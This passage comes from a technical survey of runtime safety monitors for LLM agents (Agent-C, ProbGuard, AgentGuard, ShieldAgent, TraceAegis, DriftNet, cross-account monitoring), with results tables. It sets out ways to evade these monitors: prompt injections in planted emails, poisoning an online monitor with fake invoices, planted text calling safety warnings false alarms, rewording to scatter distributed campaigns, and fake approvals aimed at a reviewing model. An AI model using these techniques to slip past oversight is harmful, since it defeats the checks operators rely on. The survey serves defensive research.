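Recorded runs can't show how an agent reacts when a monitor rejects its call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* with Agent-C, which checks each tool call during generation, before the call runs.

One of Agent-C's rules covers a shop's customer service agent. Before the agent calls `get_order_details`, it must have called `find_user_id_by_email` and found a customer, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C checks the order's owner in the shop's database because the trace may not show who owns the order.

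When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. The program Z3 then checks whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rules. If so, Agent-C allows the call. Otherwise, it discards the call and prompts the model for another. If several attempts fail, Agent-C records an error message that the model can read at the next step.

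Agent-C can return to the start of the rejected call and generate from there if the model's weights are public. It can't do this with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it sends them the whole prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and Agent-C allows another call, the longer trace also complies. Some rules require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens, but Agent-C can't force the model to take it. If the model stops before taking that action, the run ends in an error state, and the guarantee for completed runs doesn't apply.

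They tested the system on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the specified policy.

| Model and task | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Completed within policy without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
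| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

These agents could still finish their work under enforcement. They did much better than the blocked agents in the τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues describe. This may be because Agent-C gives the model another chance to produce an acceptable call, but the studies also differ in other ways.

Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks for retail and 17 for airlines, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 29.4% of the retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model caused harm in any of these tasks, retail or airline.

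### Full conformance can leave attacks uncovered

Perfect conformance means no run broke a rule. It doesn't show how many attacks the rules would prevent, because an empty set of rules would also have 100% conformance while preventing none.

Of the 576 successful banking attacks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, 173 never broke the payee rule. A bank that used Agent-C to enforce that rule perfectly would still not stop those 173.

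Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful only if it breaks the policy and achieves the attacker's goal, so 100% conformance guarantees the zero harm they report. The zero harm is not separate evidence of coverage. They also designed the adversarial tasks so that each attacker's goal violates the policy, for example by returning another customer's order or sending a refund to the wrong payment method, so no task tests an attack that the policy fails to forbid.

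The same shop could face such attacks because its retail policy accepts an email address, or a name and zip code, as proof of identity. Someone who knows a customer's email address could pose as that customer and cancel a pending order without breaking the policy.

Agent-C's record of approvals has a similar weakness. Before certain changes, the rules require a call to `action_confirmed`, a tool that records the user's approval. The agent makes this call itself, so a trace can satisfy the rule even if the agent never asked the user.

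Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from the shop's policy. Their handwritten rule for `get_user_details` lets the agent retrieve details only for the customer it has just identified. The generated rule, as printed in the paper, requires the agent to identify some customer first but doesn't require the details to belong to that customer, so a customer could give their own email address and then ask for someone else's details.

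The researchers describe both versions as correct. They tested the generated rules only on the ordinary retail tasks, where conformance was 100%, the same as with the handwritten rules.

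## A Markov chain that forecasts unsafe states

The payee rule returns "violated" only when the agent attempts the forbidden transfer. But some harms build up over several steps, and an earlier warning would leave time to ask a person or redirect the agent. ProbGuard tries to give that warning by estimating, after each step, how likely the run is to become unsafe later. *Pro²Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and a 2026 revision renamed the system ProbGuard.

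One example is a household robot that a user tells to heat a fork in a microwave. The unsafe state is reached when the fork is inside and the microwave is on. In the Markov chain learned from past runs, the chance of eventually reaching that state is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. If the operator tolerates at most 5%, the monitor intervenes when the fork goes in, two steps before the unsafe state.

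### From observations to an alarm

ProbGuard describes a situation by predicates, which are yes-or-no questions taken from the safety rule. For the microwave, they are "is the fork inside?" and "is the microwave on?", so the run starts at (0, 0) and the unsafe state is (1, 1). With k predicates, there are at most 2ᵏ states.

The vectors become the states of a discrete-time Markov chain. Such a chain has a finite set of states and, for each state, a list of next-state probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state.

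To learn the probabilities, ProbGuard counts transitions in recorded runs. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of times state j came directly after state i, and nᵢ the total number of transitions out of i. The plain frequency nᵢⱼ/nᵢ would give zero to any transition that happens to be missing from the recordings, so ProbGuard uses Laplace smoothing:

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

Here kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i, and Wang and colleagues set α to 1. Transitions the designer has ruled out as impossible keep a probability of zero.

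In this invented example, a robot must not leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The states are Off (the stove is off), Attended (the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen) and Unattended (the stove is on and the robot is elsewhere). The robot can't go from Off to Unattended in one step, because it has to be in the kitchen to turn on the stove. Each cell shows the count from the recorded runs, followed by the smoothed probability.

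| Current state | Next: Off | Next: Attended | Next: Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 79 → 80/100 = 0.80 | 19 → 20/100 = 0.20 | impossible, 0 |
| Attended | 14 → 15/50 = 0.30 | 29 → 30/50 = 0.60 | 4 → 5/50 = 0.10 |

ProbGuard normally calculates over the rest of the run, but it can also look a fixed number of steps ahead. This example uses two steps to keep the arithmetic short. From Attended, the robot leaves at the first step with probability 0.10, or stays and leaves at the second with probability 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. The chance of staying safe is 1 − 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.84. From Off, the only dangerous path is to turn on the stove and then leave, with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, so the chance of staying safe is 0.98.

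The monitor raises an alarm when the chance of staying safe is below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it raises no alarm in the Off state and raises an alarm as soon as the robot turns on the stove, while the robot is still in the kitchen.

Smoothing matters most when the recordings contain no accidents. If none of the 47 transitions out of Attended had led to Unattended, plain frequencies would put the risk at zero and the monitor could never give a warning. Smoothing would put it at 1/50, or 2% per step.

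After an alarm, the operator can have ProbGuard halt the run or ask the user. In a third mode, called "reflect", ProbGuard adds a note to the agent's prompt with the rule at risk, the current state and the estimated probability, but the agent still chooses its next action.

### A finite-state monitor with learned alarm states

Once training ends, the probabilities in ProbGuard's chain don't change. Each state then has one fixed forecast, and a fixed threshold either makes it an alarm state or doesn't. For the kitchen, the whole monitor fits in a small table:

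| State | Chance of staying safe | Alarm at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.98 | no |
| Attended | 0.84 | yes |
| Unattended | 0 | yes |

A finite-state monitor that moves to whichever state the predicates indicate, and raises an alarm in the last two, gives the same verdicts. An equivalent monitor exists for any fixed chain with finitely many states and a fixed threshold. ProbGuard can run as such a monitor by computing the forecast for every state in advance and looking it up at each step.

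Checking a rule with a deadline requires a finite amount of memory. For a rule that a car must stop within 100 time steps of a yellow light, Wang and colleagues add an automaton that counts down from 100 and moves to a violated state if the car hasn't stopped in time. It has 103 states: one for no pending deadline, 101 for the values from 100 to 0, and one for a violation. Each state of the chain then pairs a traffic situation with an automaton state, so the combined monitor is still finite.

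The learned model therefore determines which states raise an alarm, and the resulting rule can be a bad one. At θ = 0.9, the kitchen monitor enforces the rule "the stove must never be on", which is useless for a robot that cooks. The five approval rules of Kekatos and colleagues had a similar problem on AgentDojo, where they turned into bans on whole types of action. The kitchen predicates don't distinguish a robot about to leave from one about to stir the soup.

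The threshold is also a coarse control, because a chain with n states allows at most n + 1 different sets of alarm states. Any θ above 0.84 and up to 0.98 gives the same kitchen monitor. In one of Wang and colleagues' driving scenarios, a left turn, a slow car's forecast chance of avoiding a collision is 52.85% when the way is clear and 43.22% when another vehicle has priority. A threshold of 0.3 therefore raises an alarm in neither state, 0.5 only in the second, and 0.7 in both.

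Although *Why Formal Monitors Fail* recommends probabilistic monitors for diverse attacks, any wider coverage ProbGuard has would come from many sequences leading to the same alarm state, as it does for an outcome rule.

### Early warnings and their cost

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and on household tasks. The driving system, Apollo, combines neural networks with handwritten control logic and contains no language model. For each driving scenario, the researchers learned a chain from 30 drives and measured how many seconds before a violation ProbGuard raised an alarm.

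| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stopping at a red light, case 1 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stopping at a red light, case 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stopping at a red light, case 3 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, left turn | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, another situation | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Stopping in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
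| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor gave a warning before every violation. At θ = 0.3, the earliest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, and there were no false alarms on safe drives from six scenarios. But three of the seven warnings at that setting came less than a second ahead. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimeters in 0.01 seconds, which is less time than the monitor takes to compute its forecast.

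The original abstract reports a longest warning of 38.66 seconds, but this came from the strictest setting, which also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

Wang and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier system that predicts traffic violations from how close measurements such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. At its strictest setting, ProbGuard warns at least as early as REDriver in every scenario. But at θ = 0.3, it warns earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in only two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. Wang and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for REDriver, so the comparison doesn't show which system predicts better.

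In the household tests, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks from SafeAgentBench, a collection of simulated household jobs with safety hazards. Wang and colleagues learned the chain for each task from 30 runs of that task. The last two columns below are derived from their results.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
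| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Reflect, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The reflect mode reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37%, and the agent kept 80.4% of its baseline task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behavior by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about a sixth as many tasks as before.

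The halting results also roughly indicate how well the forecasts separate unsafe runs from harmless ones. Without a monitor, the shares of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so every run seems to have been counted as one or the other. If the monitor doesn't affect a run before the alarm, the fall in unsafe runs approximates recall, and the fall in completed runs approximates the false-positive rate.

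The ratio of recall to false positive rate is then only 1.1 at θ = 0.9 and 1.6 at θ = 0.3. Halting at random would give a ratio of 1. The payee rule reached 2.92 on GPT-4o's banking runs, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

The reflect mode reduces task completion less because the agent can continue after a false alarm. Some of its benefit may come from the safety note rather than the forecast that triggers it. Wang and colleagues don't report a test in which the agent got a safety note at every step regardless of risk, so it is uncertain how much the Markov chain contributes.

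None of these experiments involved prompt injection. In the household tests, the danger came from the task or from how the agent carried it out, and in the driving tests it came from traffic and the car's own decisions. The 65.37% and 93.60% figures measure how much ProbGuard reduced safety failures, not its recall on attacks.

### What the sample-size guarantee covers

ProbGuard's training algorithm can keep collecting runs until a sample-size condition holds. Wang and colleagues prove a "probably approximately correct" guarantee for when it does, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training runs, the learned chain's estimate of the chance of staying safe is within ε of the true value.

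For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculated number of runs needed is 530 to about 100,000 for household chains and 185 to 1,016 for driving chains. The driving figures hold only with plain frequencies instead of smoothing, and the guarantee then covers only the safety property that the monitor checks, rather than a whole family of temporal properties.

The lowest of these numbers matches what Hoeffding's inequality requires for estimating a single proportion, ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 184.4. The experiments used 30 runs per chain, for which the same formula gives an error of up to 0.25, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data.

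Even a chain that meets the condition may be too imprecise for a strict threshold. In Wang and colleagues' stove example, the estimated chance of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9. With ε = 0.1, the true chance could be as high as 0.96, in which case the alarm would be a mistake.

Smoothing is impractical for the driving chains because the car stays in the same abstract state at more than 99.9% of steps, so small errors in the learned probabilities can cause large errors in the forecast. For example, if a state leads to a crash with probability 0.00001 per step, to safety with the same probability, and otherwise doesn't change, the eventual chance of a crash is 50%. If the learned probabilities are each off by 0.000005, at 0.000005 for a crash and 0.000015 for safety, the forecast falls to 25%.

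The guarantee limits only the error from having too few runs. It assumes that the real process is a Markov chain over the chosen predicates, and Wang and colleagues call this assumption a primary threat to their results. If a robot usually leaves the stove when the doorbell rings, and no predicate records the doorbell, the forecast risk will be too low after a ring and too high otherwise, no matter how many runs they collect.

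Above all, the guarantee assumes that future runs come from the same process as the training runs, with the same mix of tasks and environments and an agent that behaves the same way. A new version of the language model can break this assumption. The reflect mode can also break it, because training runs without warning notes don't show how the agent behaves after reading one.

### When an attacker chooses the next step

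An attacker changes the process deliberately. In the attack from a stolen account, the agent zips a patent application, deletes the original and then deletes all ZIP files. ProbGuard looks well suited to this attack because the two parts of the unsafe state "no copy exists" come true one after the other, and the document is one step from being lost once the original is gone.

Suppose that in ordinary use the agent has left this state 198 times, and only once by deleting the archive. With two possible next states, the smoothed risk is (1 + 1)/(198 + 2), or 1%. The monitor therefore estimates a 99% chance that the next state will be safe and raises no alarm. But the attacker's next request is to delete all ZIP files, and the agents that Li and colleagues tested usually carried out such final steps.

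The 1% estimate may be accurate for ordinary users. Collecting more ordinary runs would make it more precise, but no more accurate for an attacker.

Including attacks in the training data would raise the forecast by an amount that depends on how common they are. If attackers made one in ten visits to this state, the forecast risk would be about 10%. If they made one in a hundred, it would be about 2%. Their share of the training data is a poor guide to whether the user in a particular session is an attacker.

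Some attacks also have no partly unsafe state that could trigger a warning. In the banking example, the same transfer makes both "the payee is unknown" and "the money has been sent" true. Before the transfer, a chain built only on the payee rule's predicates can only predict the average risk for ordinary runs. A designer could add a predicate for "the agent has read an email with an unknown account number", but invoices from new suppliers would also make it true.

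The reflect mode also relies on the agent to correct itself, which is a weakness because a prompt injection may already control what the agent does. An attacker could write in a planted email that any safety warnings are false alarms. Halting the run or asking the user doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but halting at θ = 0.9 stopped most of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed.

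### Updating the model while the agent runs

ProbGuard's chain is fixed before deployment, and Wang and colleagues leave online updates to future work. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) instead keeps learning while the agent runs. It models the agent as a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from what happens next. The process has states, actions and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward for each transition and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

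For example, a coding agent chooses to run its tests, which then pass, fail or time out, each with some probability. A Markov chain merges the choice and the outcome into a single transition.

AgentGuard records each tool call as a transition and updates how often each transition has occurred. A background program periodically recalculates the probabilities the operator cares about and can trigger an alert when one crosses a limit. In Koohestani's example, RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs, forms a hypothesis and then searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. The monitoring is meant to detect loops and wasted effort. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no attack tests, recall or false-positive rates.

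Keeping the agent's choices separate could help against attackers, because a program can then calculate the highest probability of reaching a state over all possible choices. Suppose that in some state, a banking agent chooses to pay an unknown account 1% of the time, and the bank accepts 99% of such payments. A Markov chain forecasts a risk of about 1% for the next step. In the decision process, the maximum risk is at least 99%, and an attacker who controls the agent's choices can achieve it.

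That maximum doesn't depend on how often the agent has made the bad choice, provided the model includes that choice. But a banking agent can call the transfer tool at almost any time, so the maximum would be high in almost every state, and a monitor based on it would flag nearly every harmless run. The calculation is more useful before deployment, to check whether the agent can reach the harm at all. For RepairAgent, Koohestani uses the maximum to predict successful repairs. There it gives the best result that any choices could achieve, rather than the result to expect from this agent.

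Online updating would help when the agent's tasks or its language model change, because after enough runs the chain's probabilities would reflect the new behavior. With updating, the monitor is no longer equivalent to one fixed finite-state monitor, since the same state can raise an alarm at one time and not at another.

An attacker can raise the estimated chance of staying safe by supplying some of the data. Suppose an agent has read an email with an unknown account number in 100 runs, and then paid that account in 20 of them. Ignoring smoothing, the estimated chance of staying safe is 0.80, so with a threshold of θ = 0.9 every such email raises an alarm. The attacker then sends 100 fake invoices, which the agent reads in separate runs and doesn't pay. The estimate becomes 180/200 = 0.90, which is no longer below the threshold, so the attacker can put the real injection in the next email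 without that email raising an alarm.

An attacker could also push the estimates the other way and cause so many false alarms that operators stop responding. Updating only from runs that a person has reviewed, or limiting how much any one sender can affect the counts, would make both attacks harder, but it would also slow the adaptation that makes online updating attractive. Koohestani doesn't test AgentGuard against manipulated data.

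Nobody appears to have published a test of a Markov monitor on a benchmark of attacks against agents. ProbGuard is the only study of probabilistic safety among the 38 that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, and they mention AgentGuard only as work outside that set. The detectors examined in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* include rules, automata, graph models, sequence models and LLM judges, but no Markov chain.

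AgentDojo's recorded runs could be used for such a test, with the payee rule as the comparison. Harmless runs for training would be scarce, since Kekatos and colleagues had only 25 from GPT-4o in banking. Training on data from another benchmark might not solve this. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide*, detectors trained on synthetic traces from the AgentDrift benchmark did no better than chance at telling hijacked AgentDojo runs from harmless ones.

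## Monitors fitted to example traces

ProbGuard learns only the probabilities of moving between states that its designer has chosen. A monitor can also learn from example traces how much weight to give a written rule, what counts as a normal run, or the entire mapping from a trace to a verdict.

A learned monitor can handle diverse attacks only if it also catches attacks absent from its training data. These attacks may use new wording or cause new actions. Suppose the training data contain a planted email that asks the agent to "pay the March difference", after which the agent calls `send_money`. An email that asks it to "settle the open balance" uses new wording but leads to the same call. An email that makes the agent change the account password leads to a new sequence of actions. New wording alone can't mislead a monitor that reads only tool names, but a monitor that reads the text may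 have learned to recognize the phrase from the training email and so miss the reworded one.

### Learned weights on written rules

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents, such as a company handbook, and write them in temporal logic. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action and uses tools and language models to decide which of their conditions are true.

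Each rule has a learned weight. Let S₁ be the total weight of the rules that hold if the agent takes the action, and S₀ the total weight of those that hold if it doesn't. ShieldAgent computes

P(act) = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₀)

and allows the action if P(act) − P(don't act) is at least a threshold ε.

In an invented example, a bank has two rules: "never pay an unknown payee", with weight 2, and "pay approved invoices on the due date", with weight 1. A new supplier's approved invoice is due today. Paying it satisfies only the invoice rule, so S₁ = 1. Not paying satisfies only the payee rule, so S₀ = 2. P(act) is 2.72/(2.72 + 7.39), or 0.27, and the difference between the probabilities of paying and not paying is 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46. With ε = 0, ShieldAgent blocks the payment. If the invoice rule had weight 3, P(act) would be 0.73 and ShieldAgent would allow the payment.

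Training sets the weights using actions labeled safe or unsafe. If this payment is labeled "safe", the training error is 0.46, and training shifts weight from the payee rule to the invoice rule. The error reaches zero once the two weights are equal, so training does not fit P(act) to the actual share of such payments that are safe. The 0.73 is therefore a score from 0 to 1, not an estimated frequency like the 0.75 in the earlier banking example.

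If all the rules for an action are prohibitions, not acting satisfies them all. With ε = 0, breaking any rule with a positive weight then blocks the action, however small the weight. The weights affect the verdict only if some rule calls for the action or the operator sets ε below zero. They also can't help catch a harm that no rule covers. ShieldAgent can catch a new sequence of actions, but only for the same reason that an outcome rule can.

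The test set contains 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent, half of them unsafe. The unsafe runs come from two attack methods, one that corrupts the agent's memory and one that alters the web pages it visits. ShieldAgent's false-positive rate was 5.6% on the memory attacks and 4.0% on the web page attacks. The paper's headline recall of 90.1% is the share of violated rules that ShieldAgent identified, not the share of attacks it caught. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, the reported accuracies of 90.4% and 91.7% imply that it caught roughly 87% of attacks.

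When GPT-4o checked the same rules one by one and raised an alarm if any seemed broken, its false-positive rates were 18.1% and 15.0%. Some of ShieldAgent's advantage may come from the weights, but it also has better tools for checking conditions.

Chen and colleagues don't specify which examples they used to fit the weights, and they held out no attack type. ShieldAgent reached 94.1% accuracy on another benchmark, whose attacks alter the user's instructions or the images on a page, but without knowing the training examples, we can't assume those attacks were new to it.

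Results were less impressive when ShieldAgent gave feedback to a running agent. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose on all six websites, for example from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, but the highest share on any site was 80.5%.

### A profile of normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains only on normal runs, as Forrest and colleagues did with Unix programs, so the training data contains no attacks.

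One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the valid symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments, and then fetches a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it might fetch the orthopedics and psychiatry checklists in either order. The 18 departments form 306 ordered pairs, so a list of whole sequences would need an example of each.

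TraceAegis avoids this by learning which tools are at the same level of the workflow. It splits the patient's run into two units, "keywords, recommendation, orthopedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry", so a new combination of familiar departments raises no alarm. The published scores imply that TraceAegis flagged about 10 of 300 normal clinic runs with the splitting and about 146 of 300 without it.

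A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopedics. To check a new run, TraceAegis first looks for unfamiliar units. If there are none, a language model compares the run's conditions with the learned ones. A referral to psychiatry for back pain passes the first check but should fail the second.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, the clinic agent and one that handles purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs have an unseen sequence of calls, caused by malicious tool responses or requests outside the agent's job. The other half have a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The results below use DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, and the false alarms are calculated from the published precision and accuracy.

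| Agent and monitor | Unseen sequences flagged | Familiar sequences with wrong content flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, TraceAegis | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | about 10 of 300 |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 alone | 120 of 150 | 113 of 150 | about 15 of 300 |
| Purchasing, TraceAegis | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | about 21 of 300 |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 alone | 143 of 150 | 84 of 150 | about 12 of 300 |

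The results depend heavily on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis flagged about 36% of normal clinic runs. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that testers created in a production agent. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for that exercise.

This is good evidence that a profile can catch unseen sequences when the agent has a fixed workflow. Both benchmark agents have one, and the company's agent follows a five-stage process. The normal test runs cover the same jobs as the training runs, so the test doesn't show how often the monitor would flag new kinds of legitimate work, which a general office assistant would do every day. Many of the wrong-content cases, such as sending a purchase request to the wrong division, are also closer to mistakes than to attacks.

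The training runs must also be free of attacks. TraceAegis never removes a learned relationship between tools, so an unnoticed attack in those runs could cause it to accept the same sequence of calls permanently.

### A classifier for whole traces

A model trained on traces that include attacks can learn to detect them directly. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) converts each step of a trace, including the tool's output, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It adds four features that describe, among other things, whether an action is aimed at someone outside the user's contacts, which is close to what the recipient rule of Kekatos and colleagues checks. A small neural network processes the whole sequence and predicts whether an attacker hijacked the agent. It also labels each step as normal, as the point where the injection entered, as hijacked, or as an injection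 that the agent resisted.

They trained the monitor on AgentDrift, their collection of 12,536 synthetic traces in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. On 1,722 test traces, it missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms, for a recall of about 98.4% and a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. It flagged none of the 218 traces in which the agent resisted the injection.

Some of the attacks were harder to spot. In brief hijacks, the agent obeys the attacker for a step or two and then returns to its task. In delayed hijacks, it acts on the injection only after further normal steps. A simple classifier based on surface features, retrained on the same data, caught 11.1% of the brief hijacks and 17.1% of the delayed ones, whereas DriftNet caught 98.6% and 93.2%. In *AgentDrift* (2026), such a classifier caught 55.4% of all attacks and flagged 10.5% of harmless traces. About one attack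 in five contained none of the cues it could detect.

DriftNet was tested on new tasks, but with types of attack that had appeared in its training data, and one language model had generated all the traces. A lookup based on the fictional user's identity can tell attacked traces from the rest with 86% accuracy. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that their network could pick up this pattern from the text.

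### Attacks left out of training

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* includes a rebuilt version of DriftNet's design, which was among the detectors that failed to transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo. Surface content, such as fixed strings in the planted text, separated attacks from harmless runs within each benchmark, which helps explain the failure. A detector that relies on such a string is vulnerable to new wording, even if the agent's actions stay the same. The identity clue isn't the main problem, because holding out the fictional users or the tasks reduced performance only a little.

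Tools absent from the training traces caused a different failure. Some detectors represent every unfamiliar tool by a single "unknown" input. This input never occurs in training, so its effect on the score is arbitrary. When the share of familiar tools in the test traces fell below about 50%, the ranking of the detectors reversed. Randomly replacing known tools with "unknown" during training largely fixed the problem.

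AgentDojo and AgentDrift have different attacks, agents and definitions of a successful attack, and only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. The failure to transfer to AgentDojo therefore doesn't show how much recall a classifier loses when only the attack is new.

Skynet's test on unseen types of anomaly comes closer and includes a false-positive rate. But its harmless and anomalous traces come from different sources, so a detector could score well by recognising the source rather than the anomaly.

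The cleanest comparison uses web requests instead of agent traces. *Escalate or Close* (2026) describes detectors that select requests for closer inspection, with an escalation budget of 5%. One of the seven attack families was path traversal, in which an attacker requests files outside a website's public folder.

| Detector | Traversal attacks escalated, family in training | Same attacks, family left out |
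|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| Counts of short text sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% |

The losses varied by attack family. On four of the seven, ModernBERT came within two percentage points of Jev, a language model that had no attack examples to learn from. Chance also affected the results, since ten training runs of ModernBERT scored between 50% and 81% on the unseen traversal attacks.

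A set of fixed rules escalated between 81% and 100% of every family. This counts against the claim that diversity favors learning, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. Path traversal is a well-known attack, so whoever wrote the rules very likely knew about it, while the classifiers were not trained on it. The result still shows that a classifier with near-perfect recall on the attacks it was trained on can miss almost half of a new family, and that an average over all families can hide this.

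For agents, the most relevant evidence on unseen sequences comes from TraceAegis, which learns what is normal. There is no comparable evidence for the supervised classifiers. An operator considering one should train it with each type of attack left out in turn, test it on that type, and look at the worst result, along with the false-positive rate on unfamiliar harmless tasks.

### Harmful work split across accounts

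All of these monitors judge one trace at a time. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who exploit this. The attacker is the customer, and the agents do what the customer asks. A coordinating program splits the harmful task into pieces that look like ordinary engineering and sends them to agents under different accounts, without revealing the harmful goal.

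Attackers have already done something similar. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign against thirty targets in which an outside program gave the company's coding agent small tasks that seemed innocent. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues built their own version of the attack to attempt difficult computer security exercises. A standard monitor, in which GPT-4.1 mini scored each conversation separately, detected it only about 20% of the time at modest false-positive rates. The same monitor detected essentially every attack that split the work within a single conversation.

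Their defense keeps this monitor and adds a memory shared by all accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An embedding model then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, and the system adds the request to the most similar cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough. When a cluster has collected enough suspicious material from different sessions, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together with the current request and decides whether to refuse the current request.

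Suppose that the system refuses any request with a score of 0.8 and reviews a cluster when its three highest scores add up to at least 1.2. Three accounts send related requests with scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40. The system wouldn't refuse any of them alone, but their scores total 1.25, so the language model reads all three. Exact copies count only once, so a harmless user who keeps retrying the same request doesn't trigger a review. Brown and colleagues tuned the real thresholds on separate data but didn't train a classifier on attacks.

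To test the system, they mixed attacks into harmless coding and web conversations.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
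| 100 | each conversation alone | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, even a late one, so timing also matters. With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the shared memory reduced the paper's measure of time to detection by about a third, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4.

The improvement is moderate, and Brown and colleagues report that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A large service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation. Clusters can also connect unrelated people. If thirty students work on the same security assignment, their requests will resemble a coordinated campaign.

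Six testers with full access to the system's internals attacked it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could spread a campaign over several clusters and delay the review, so the final version considers related clusters together. New wording is a problem here too, because the system finds the pieces of a campaign by similarity of meaning. The testers also tried to deceive the reviewing model with fake approvals, and the defense caught this in 528 of 644 sessions. The defense unexpectedly helped against ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, because attackers reused variants of the same text under different accounts.

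Recall on single conversations is low partly because no monitor that sees only one conversation can distinguish an attacker's piece of the work from an identical request by an honest engineer. This limit follows from Ferrando's condition on abstractions, and training on more single traces can't remove it.

When one operator controls all the agents, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends watching the coordinating agent, since its trace contains every request it sends to the others. In Brown and colleagues' attack, the monitor can't see the coordinator, so it has to infer from the pieces of the attack that they are connected.

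A formal monitor can also check traces from several accounts together. For example, a bank could apply the daily payment limit described earlier to the combined payments of all its customers' agents to one recipient, because those payments share the recipient's account number. The parts of a distributed cyberattack may have no such value in common, in which case the monitor needs a measure of similarity to group related traces.

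## A verified policy engine and an LLM judge on the same traces

A coding agent usually works in a terminal, where a single tool runs any command the model writes. The agent lists files, installs software and uploads databases through this same tool, so the tool's name doesn't show what the agent is doing. The command's text doesn't always show it either. For instance, `python report.py` starts a script but doesn't show what the script does.

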